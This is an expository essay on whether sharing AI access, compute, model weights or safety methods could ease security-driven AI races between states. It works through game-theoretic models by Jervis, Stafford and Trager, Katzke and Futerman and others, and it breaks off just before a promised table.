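# Shared public provision of AI as a way to reduce security-driven racing

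## Why rivals hoard AI and what sharing is meant to change

Shared public provision of AI means supplying AI knowledge, access, computing power or services to many parties under common rules, so that each does not have to build and guard its own. The suppliers can be governments, international bodies or firms. Many proposals aim at fairness or development, by giving poorer countries the use of a technology they cannot afford to build, but there is also a separate argument based on security.

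A state that fears falling behind in AI has reasons to hoard. It can buy up the specialised chips and data centres that AI runs on (compute), keep its best models at home and stop its researchers from talking to foreigners. Its rivals see these steps, cannot tell whether they are precautions or preparations for an attack, and do the same. Each side then hurries because the other might be ahead. Advocates of sharing hope to interrupt this security-driven racing. They reason that a state would have less cause to build advanced AI first if it could count on being able to use it, whoever built it.

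### The security dilemma

The pattern is older than AI, and writers on AI still use the account of it that the political scientist Robert Jervis gave in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the householder without threatening the neighbours. Britain, by contrast, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, even if Britain did not intend to use it that way. Governments that overlook this make matters worse, because they take a rival's objection to their "defensive" arms as proof that the rival is hostile.

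Jervis models the problem with two simple games, in which each of two sides either cooperates by holding back or defects by arming. In the Stag Hunt, both sides like mutual restraint best and arm only because they doubt each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the other holds back. In a single round, arming is then the better choice whatever the other side does, and restraint becomes rational only if the game repeats indefinitely. In both games, the worst outcome for a side is to hold back while the other arms, and Jervis argues that fear of being exploited in this way drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else.

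A state needs less confidence in its rival's restraint when being exploited would do it less harm. Suppose, for example, that a state in a Stag Hunt values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2 and being exploited at −10. Holding back is the better choice only if the state puts the chance that its rival will also hold back above 12 in 13, or about 92%. If being exploited is instead valued at 1, which is still the worst outcome, any chance above 50% is enough. Jervis adds that a state that can survive being cheated need not guess at all, since it can wait to see what its rival does. The American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb centred on whether the country could survive a Soviet lead. Opponents thought its margin of safety was large enough, while advocates held that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

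A passage in Jervis closely resembles the case for sharing AI. States that depend on foreign supplies often try to control the sources, which was part of the reason Japan pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Jervis writes that an international authority able to guarantee access would remove this motive, but that no such authority exists.

The dilemma's severity depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, which means asking whether it is easier to take an opponent's territory than to hold one's own, and whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more or less than a dollar spent on attack. The second is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A line of forts cannot advance, so building one does not usually alarm a neighbour. Most weapons are harder to classify, and the Spanish statesman Salvador de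 Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states with modest demands can be safe together |
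| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an offensive build-up gives warning | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

Jervis thought that most periods of history resembled the world in which forces look alike but defence is stronger. Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous world, in which forces look alike and attack is stronger, because its leaders wrongly believed that attackers had a large advantage. Trenches and machine guns had in fact given the advantage to defenders, but states behaved as if attack were stronger.

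### Where AI falls

AI meant for attack is hard to tell from AI meant for defence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss this problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, whose civilian and military forms are often the same. Software that plans a supply chain, for example, can also coordinate a swarm of armed drones. In the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020 the combatants quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe think that AI could cut such conversions from months to hours. To rule this out, inspectors would have to see code and data that states guard as military and commercial secrets. Governments could still choose to keep military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate networks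 and distinct hardware.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also argues that AI capabilities are harder to measure than stocks of planes and missiles. Tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead, and both might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

Whether AI favours the attacker is much less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that tools that help engineers find and fix software flaws will also help intruders find them, and according to one study it cites, offence already has the advantage in biosecurity. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives the war in Ukraine as a counterexample, since cheap drones and dense sensor coverage there have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured assaults. Some analysts fear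 that AI could locate an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers and make a disarming first strike possible. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this very unlikely because the defender can use decoys and move unpredictably, and the attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions.

Even without an offensive weapon, AI may reward whoever moves first. An early lead could reinforce itself, because better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how quickly this might shift the balance of power. A state that expects this has a reason to rush its own development or disrupt its rival's. AI fairly clearly belongs among the technologies whose offensive and defensive uses look alike, and leaders who believe in a self-reinforcing lead will behave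 as if offence had the advantage too. The doubly dangerous world would then arise partly from what leaders believe, as it did in 1914.

Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, uses Jervis's two variables to argue that very advanced AI could move states from the most dangerous world to the most stable. It could design and mass-produce defensive systems, along with ways of verifying that they are only defensive. Drexler may be right that AI could eventually do this, but the argument relies on AI of roughly superhuman ability, which states would have to build first, while still as suspicious of each other as they are now.

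### Whether there is a race, and what drives it

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. First, a country that races may lose. Second, it may provoke a war, since a state that sees its rival nearing a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else) may attack while it still can. Third, because advanced AI is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety, developers in a hurry may build something that nobody controls, and then it would hardly matter which country had been ahead.

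However, they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. In public, at least, China does not talk or act as though it were trying to get there before the United States, and they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington has also been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Public conduct is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide, so this is only a reason for doubt. The defence analyst Paul Scharre reaches a compatible view for different reasons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* summarises his argument that military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending in real arms races, and that the rivalry looks more like an ordinary security dilemma.

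American officials have been less hesitant. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", and the president has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who collect these statements, warn that they could bring about the race they describe, because China may feel compelled to join.

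Fear is only one reason to race to develop AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes a race between two superpowers from a race between a handful of companies fighting for market share. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) calls it tempting but misleading to project the companies' race onto nations. Garrison Lovely argues in a book excerpt that AI Frontiers published in October 2026 that stopping the race is entirely possible, and that business interests stand in the way. Prestige is another motive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Barnhart on its role in the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, with possible parallels in the rivalry between the United States and China.

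Shared provision can directly reduce only one of these motives, fear. A company will still want customers if its rivals have guaranteed access to a model, and a government seeking national prestige gains none from using a foreign one. Shared provision might weaken these other motives indirectly, since free public services could shrink the profits at stake and a joint project could spread the credit, but those effects are incidental to the security argument. The motives also overlap. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, which has a commercial interest in policies that favour competition. Reassurance will not remove fear when it is used to argue for other goals.

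### What states and firms can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) divides benefit sharing into sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits. A share of the profits does little for a government that worries about being attacked or coerced. The security risk of sharing an item depends on how much it would help a rival build dangerous systems of its own, and the list below runs roughly from least to most sensitive by that measure. The list also separates public goods, which are open to all, from club goods, which members share and outsiders lack only because the members exclude them.

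| What the supplier shares | Public or club good | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Public once published | No |
| Test results | Club among testing bodies; public if published | Not past results; future ones, yes |
| Hosted access to models | Club | Yes, at once |
| Compute | Club, and one user's hours are lost to the others | Rented time, yes; delivered chips, hardly |
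| Model weights | Public if anyone may download them; club if only members hold them | No |
| Training know-how | Club while it stays among members' staff | No |
| Joint control of development | Club | A member can lose its seat but keeps what it has learned |

Safety methods are the easiest to give away, because the giver benefits too. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, and Rendall and colleagues infer that every state has an incentive to share solutions, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask how far such knowledge is a public good. Government bodies that evaluate AI can share test methods and the evidence behind them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network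 of AISIs?* (2025) lists the advantages for the British and American institutes, including a lower risk that developers move to wherever standards are weakest. None of this gives lagging countries access to a powerful model, so it can ease fears of an accident more readily than fears of a rival's strength.

With hosted access, the supplier runs the model on its own machines and users send requests over a network. A recipient of the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, can run and alter the model without the supplier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership that would train a frontier model on jointly acquired compute. Users in the member countries could then reach the model through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country could hold the weights, adapt them and offer access locally. The choice matters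 to a member that worries about its supply, because a local body with the weights could run the model without relying on the central service.

Publishing the weights goes further, because nobody can recall them once they are available for download, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stresses. How much capacity a release transfers depends on what it includes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes releases of weights alone from those that also include training data, training code and documentation. Fuller releases begin to convey know-how, which helps recipients build the next model as well as use the current one.

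### How sharing is supposed to slow a race

The security case for shared provision is that sharing makes being behind less harmful. The party that is behind (the laggard) then fears its position less and races less, so the leader can ease off too. In Jervis's terms, sharing raises the value of the worst outcome, as in the step from −10 to 1 above, so a state needs much less trust to choose restraint.

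Sharing works best if both sides are in something like a Stag Hunt, where each prefers mutual restraint to winning. A state that prefers winning is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where making defeat less harmful does not by itself make restraint the better choice. Repeated interaction could, but not if a state expects to gain a decisive advantage, since it would then have no later round to worry about.

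The chain can also fail because the shared service does not address the lagging state's fears. A government may have excellent foreign AI in its hospitals and tax offices and still worry that its neighbour's AI will find its submarines. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states in that position would want assurances that AI development will not upset the balance of power among the major states, or that it will not undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent. Access to a model provides neither assurance. Jervis is similarly sceptical about economic ties, which did not prevent the First World War. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second.

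The supplier can also cut off access. Jervis observes that the side which can credibly threaten to end a valuable relationship can exploit the other, as de Gaulle did by threatening to wreck the Common Market unless his partners gave way. He says statesmen resist interdependence for this reason. The Bennett School of Public Policy essay accuses the United States of using its control of key global infrastructure to punish countries that fall out of line, and describes governments across Europe and Asia now looking for ways to avoid becoming economic hostages. A laggard whose access can be revoked might well accept the service and still build its own models as fast as before.

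Giving the laggard something that the supplier cannot take back would answer that worry, but it might also help the laggard overtake the leader. Jervis concedes in a footnote that benefits make the other side more cooperative only if they do not also make it better able to threaten the giver. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, applies the same caution to AI: sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its capability to attack. The leader has fears too, and a transfer that reassures the laggard may persuade the leader to speed up. Some Americans argue for a healthy lead because it would give them time to make AI safe.

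To limit this kind of exposure, Jervis proposes breaking one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it has not. This approach suits hosted access and rented compute, which the supplier can deliver month by month in return for evidence of restraint, but not weights and know-how, which the recipient keeps permanently once it has them.

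## Models of trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a technology-for-restraint bargain, in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up pursuing another, more dangerous kind. The model assumes that no outside authority can enforce the deal, so it lasts only if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The laggard keeps any know-how it has received, but the leader can still withhold the next piece. The model shows when that is enough to sustain the bargain.

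### How the model works

Two states each hold units of AI knowledge, and one starts with more. They play an indefinite number of rounds, each with four steps.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states. Both events depend on chance.
3. If a discovery takes a state to a certain threshold, that state has built "transformative AI" and the race ends. Nobody knows beforehand where the threshold is, and each discovery that extends the frontier has the same chance of reaching it.
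4. Otherwise, the leading state may hand over some or all of the units that the other lacks.

Each unit yields a fixed benefit every round. A state that holds a unit alone gets the whole benefit, while two states that hold the same unit split it equally. Once a state reaches the threshold first, in every later round it receives a prize and the loser receives a penalty.

Without an agreement, the states usually race, each doing research until one wins or falls too far behind and gives up. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery it gives the laggard one older unit of technology, which keeps the gap constant. Transfers stop when the leader reaches the threshold. If the leader skips a transfer before then, or the laggard does any research, both return to racing permanently, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

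In the model, a transfer creates no new wealth and only moves half of a unit's benefit from the leader to the laggard. The two sides gain because the laggard stops doing research that would have caused accidents and largely duplicated the leader's work. The leader has already tested the units it hands over. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, each state that does research causes average accident losses of 0.25 per round for each side. The laggard's restraint therefore saves the two sides a combined 1.5 per round, with 1 from research costs and 0.5 from accidents.

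Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader is certain to reach the threshold first, and the laggard then suffers the full penalty for losing. The laggard gives up its chance of winning because it would probably have lost anyway, and in the meantime it gains knowledge without paying for research. The security argument for sharing relies instead on a guaranteed service to make defeat less harmful. Stafford and Trager's laggard has no such protection and may fear the leader as much as before.

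### Why the size of the gap matters

If each discovery brings only small near-term benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out of the race even if the leader shares nothing. Research is then worthwhile only with a real chance at the final prize, and the laggard has almost none. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect and prove that it occurs if and only if the benefit of each discovery is below a certain level. With somewhat larger benefits, the laggard would keep going however far behind it was, but the leader may still share its technology, because the laggard's accidents would hurt the leader even if it had no fear of losing.

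Above that level, a very large lead guarantees a race. The laggard does research no matter how far behind it is, and the leader sees no reason to trade technology for restraint from a rival that is unlikely to catch up. A bargain is possible only if the laggard is close enough to worry the leader but far enough behind to doubt that it will win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In the numerical example above, where the payoff is 1 per round for winning and −4 for losing, the bargain works only at a gap of two units, because the laggard prefers to race at a gap of one and the leader prefers to race at three or more.

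High final stakes make this bargain easier to reach. The laggard will always accept if it is far enough behind. The leader will accept only up to a maximum gap, which grows with the difference between winning and losing, because the leader then gains from the trade even when its rival is distant. If losing lowers a side's payoff by 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard would accept at any gap but the leader would refuse at every gap. The Goldilocks effect also requires frequent discoveries, each with a low chance of reaching the threshold, and near-term benefits in a middle range. If those benefits are too high, both sides gain so much from cheating that they cannot sustain a bargain at any gap. These results rest partly on numerical computation, whereas the Hopeless Laggard result has a full proof.

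Low stakes complicate the use of sharing as reassurance. An arrangement that made losing less harmful would make the lagging state more willing to stand aside, but it would also give the leader less reason to share. The resulting race would be less frightening because less would depend on it, but both states would still duplicate research and cause accidents.

A laggard may also try to narrow the gap. Stafford and Trager argue that the nuclear powers agreed to provide civilian nuclear help under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because several states were close to building a bomb. A laggard in AI that draws the same lesson has a reason to get closer to the leader. Justen warns in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that if states expect the United States to reward them for slowing down, they may speed up first to gain bargaining power. Stafford and Trager's game takes the initial gap as given, so it cannot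 show how strong this temptation would be.

### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out. Stafford and Trager find that cash sometimes works where sharing technology does not, and sometimes the reverse. A laggard that takes money does no research and receives no knowledge, so the gap widens with each of the leader's discoveries. As the laggard becomes less of a threat, the leader will pay less to keep it out. If a distant laggard would drop out of a race anyway, the leader can eventually stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing again before that point. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal never starts. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

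Sharing avoids the problem because it keeps the gap constant. The laggard can resume the race at any time from the same distance behind, so the leader always has the same reason to keep its word. The cases where only sharing works are those in which discoveries come quickly but the threshold is probably still far off. Quick discoveries let a paid laggard see the end of the payments approaching.

Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could also let the laggard use its technology through an online interface without explaining how it works. They do not model this, but by their reasoning it should have much the same effect as giving cash. The laggard's hospitals and companies would benefit, but its engineers would fall further behind unless the service also helped them keep up. Each year the leader would have less to fear from cutting off access. Revocable access is one of the safest things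 for a leader to offer, but it gives the laggard little leverage over the leader.

In the basic model, each side can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions. In the first, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot make full use of its discoveries without revealing the research, and an accident would also expose it. For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, never shares. For others, the laggard stays honest even without being observed, because the threshold is so distant, or accidents are so likely or damaging, that a secret programme would not be worthwhile.

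In the second extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader must instead hand over one unit at fixed intervals. This can also work, but the gap between them now varies with luck. A leader that goes long enough without a discovery will have nothing to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell whether it is unlucky or cheating. Stafford and Trager limit only one side's information at a time, so their results do not cover cases where both rivals are uncertain about each other. They still expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a different model to show that information can also affect how dangerously states race.

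### Prisoner's Dilemma or trust dilemma

The laggard in Stafford and Trager's model wants something in return for standing aside. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that well-informed states in a race to superintelligence would hold back without getting anything in return, provided they were confident enough that their rivals were holding back too. They start from two assumptions behind the American case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that, on those assumptions, a race would bring the risks of war and loss of control that Rendall and colleagues also describe. They add that even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, the means to overturn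 democracy at home.

If all this is right, each state would rather that nobody built superintelligence than build it alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back, 2 to a state that races alone, 1 to each if both race, and 0 to a state that holds back while the other races. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each state would do better by racing even if it trusted the other to hold back.

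Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine, or about 11%. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. However, the threshold is so low partly because holding back alone (0) is only slightly worse than a two-sided race (1). If holding back alone is worth −100, the threshold rises to about 93%. Katzke and Futerman themselves count being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. They could reply that a two-sided race would end just as badly, in war or loss of control, which would lower the threshold again. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether governments see a race as roughly as dangerous as defeat.

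They also describe a state that races despite knowing the risk. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. It would hold back if something convinced it that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

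*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, works out which beliefs produce which game. It assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds, and that a side which builds alone either wins or loses control of its AI, with disastrous results for everyone. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the disaster, building alone is a bad bet when the chance of losing control is greater than W ÷ (W + D), and the race is then a Stag Hunt. This threshold is 50% if the disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of disaster were well above half. One reader objected that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value victory very highly, which would raise the threshold.

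That formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, because it concerns whether a state would build after its rival had stopped, when it would have no one to lose to. Under an agreement to build nothing, making defeat less harmful therefore cannot turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, though, it still reduces how much a state must trust its rival in order to hold back.

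The situation is different if states intend to build the technology and are deciding only how carefully to do so. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, assumes that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting what its rival has built. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c.

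Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first rather than second is worth A − B, so the temptation to accelerate is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds c, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game like the Stag Hunt, where neither country gains by accelerating if it expects the other to be careful.

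Shared provision would raise B. In an invented example, A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 20. The temptation is 0.3 × 80 = 24, which exceeds c, so both countries accelerate. If good access to the winner's AI raises B to 60, the temptation falls to 12 and joint caution becomes possible. A country should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful (12/20). If B is 80, that threshold falls to 30%. However, sharing does not remove the bad outcome in which both countries accelerate. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear the cost c whatever it does, so it will accelerate too as long as coming first is still worth more than coming second.

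Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one succeeds. Caution is then easier to sustain if countries benefit more from it than from acceleration before anyone succeeds, and if success in any one round is unlikely. A service that members lose when they accelerate would help meet the first condition. The second condition resembles Stafford and Trager's requirement that no single discovery be likely to reach the threshold. It implies that these bargains weaken as governments come to expect the decisive breakthrough soon.

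Repetition does not help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a one-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most growth but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike strengthens the incentives to compete. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Root, Abraham and colleagues, and Katzke and Futerman all rely on a danger that both sides recognise, and none of them explains how two suspicious governments would agree on its size.

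### An invented example

This example, also with invented numbers, shows how a laggard might weigh a shared service against racing. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth −100, and the effort of racing subtracts 20 either way. A laggard with a 30% chance of winning values the race at (0.3 × 100) − (0.7 × 100) − 20 = −60.

If the laggard stands aside, it receives a service worth 40 that stays available with probability 0.9. The leader may still use its superiority to dominate the laggard, in which case the laggard again loses 100. If the probability of domination is d, standing aside is worth (0.9 × 40) − 100d, or 36 − 100d. The laggard accepts if this is at least −60, the value of racing, so d can be no higher than 0.96. If the service is only 50% reliable, the limit is 0.80. If domination is certain, standing aside is worth −64 even with 90% reliability, so the laggard races. Perfect reliability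 would only make the two options equal.

The next table repeats the calculation for other chances of winning.

| Laggard's chance of winning | Value of racing | Highest acceptable d, service 90% reliable | Highest acceptable d, service 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −100 | Any | Any |
| 30% | −60 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 50% | −20 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 20 | 0.16 | 0 |

The laggard's chance of winning matters much more here than the reliability of the service. Raising that chance by ten percentage points lowers the highest d the laggard will accept by 0.20, while making the service ten points less reliable lowers it by only 0.04. A laggard with a 10% chance accepts any d, as in the Hopeless Laggard effect. One with an even chance accepts a d of at most 0.56 and would need a much better offer to accept more. If the reliable service were worth 80 instead of 40, for example, the limit would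 rise to 0.92.

A laggard that fears accidents can find the service acceptable despite a poor guarantee. Suppose it thinks that joining the race would expose it to accidents with an expected loss of 10. Racing is then worth −70 in the 30% case, and the laggard accepts the reliable service even if domination is certain. It would still refuse the unreliable service, which is worth −80 if domination is certain.

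The example treats the leader's reliability and the risk of domination as separate, but a government that expects the leader to cut off its service will probably also expect the leader to dominate it. A cut-off in an unrelated dispute would then worsen both expectations and could bring the government back into the race.

### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could use part of its lead to work on safety at the most dangerous moment, when AI was rapidly improving itself, whereas a country with a rival close behind would risk being overtaken if it paused. Aschenbrenner also expects arms control to fail in a close race. If a few months could decide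 who dominates, each side would be tempted to leave the agreement and rush ahead, and would fear that the other was about to do so. A clear leader could instead negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Justen suggests that the United States could protect its lead by sharing AI, for instance by giving competitors specialised defensive systems in return for credible promises to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American models.

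Stafford and Trager's model partly supports this argument, because a large lead does end the race when near-term benefits are small. But AI's near-term benefits do not look small. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that AI could be worth $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. The model compares benefits with the costs of research and accidents, and nobody has measured these on a common scale, so it is uncertain whether the benefits are small enough for a large lead to end the race. If they are large enough, the laggard will keep going however far behind it is. The leader also has less reason to make a deal as the gap grows, which counts against the hope that a dominant America would go on to negotiate a safety regime.

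Stafford and Trager do not test Aschenbrenner's main point, which is about time. The states in their model either do research or do none, and cannot choose to do it more slowly and carefully. A leader whose distant rival never gives up might still have years in which to be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives some support to this view. It models states that may deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so keeping it behind stops it from taking that risk. The result does not extend to a capable and highly hostile laggard, which is how many Americans who want a lead describe China.

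War is a more serious difficulty, which Stafford and Trager leave out along with sabotage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival that understood the stakes would tolerate an American project only if it thought it might win the race. It would think so only if the race were close, and then America would have no time to spare for safety. A lead large enough to be useful might therefore provoke an attack. Spies could also shrink the lead, as they did when the Soviet Union obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the present American government would use a lead to improve safety, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims.

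A technology-for-restraint bargain would give the leader much of what Aschenbrenner wants. The gap stays fixed, the rival does no research, and the leader can approach the threshold without hurrying. The laggard, however, has no assurance about how the leader will behave afterwards (d in the invented example). Justen thinks that ordinary ways of making promises credible, such as treaties, inspections and penalties agreed in advance, may stop working as one state nears a decisive advantage, because that state could then break its word with almost no consequences. Other states might therefore refuse even a deal they would like to accept. Justen suggests moving in small, reversible steps while there is still time. China, for example, could halt its programme without dismantling it and restart if the United States cheated, though restarting would help only if China could still catch up.

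## Models and games on knowing a rival's progress

A bargain made in small steps works only if each side knows roughly how far the other has progressed. Governments that overestimate a rival can also race unnecessarily. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the Second World War that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one. This suggests that rivals in AI would race less if their progress were public.

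In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period when nobody is sure how far others have got, and that a faster but more transparent race might be more stable. But Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself the danger, because developers in a hurry neglect safety. Formal models suggest that public knowledge of who is ahead can slow a race or make it more reckless, depending on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead matters.

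### A race in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

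A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team does not care who wins. The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with neglecting safety. If µ is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that a team gains little by neglecting safety.

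Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams have the same chance of winning, and each chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (e × the number of teams), or full safety if that figure is above 1. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the largest risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

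If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The leader can choose a safety level equal to the gap divided by the level of enmity without being overtaken. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, but losing is also worth 0.2 (half of the leader's 0.4), so it has no reason to try. If there were no gap, the leader would take no precautions.

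The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Risk of disaster: nobody knows | Each knows only its own capability | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, and the difference grows as capability matters more. Under private knowledge, disaster is likely only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. Under public knowledge, the two best teams only have to be close, which happens more often. The exception is the fourth row, where enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage. There, a weak team that can see it is far behind a competent rival lets the rival win.

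In this model, shared provision reduces risk by lowering enmity, e, because a rival's success is less bad for the loser if it is guaranteed use of the winner's AI. When µ is 2, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23% if everything is public. That is also lower than the 33% risk the teams would face if they kept their capabilities secret and stayed bitter enemies. But if sharing also teaches a rival to build AI, it can close the capability gap that allowed the leader to be careful, which can undo the benefit of guaranteed access.

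Extra teams increase the danger both when capabilities are public and when nobody knows them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging projects, along with building trust and sharing technology to reduce enmity. They doubt that anyone could do much to control what the teams know. Complete ignorance is also hard to arrange, since it requires developers not to know their own capabilities.

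### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption because luck sometimes lets a weaker laboratory make the discovery first. In their model, two states compete under the same three conditions of knowledge, but a higher score only makes victory more likely. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. If m is close to 0, the outcome is nearly a coin toss, and as m grows, even a small lead becomes almost certain to win.

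The next table works through their equations for two states that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.9.

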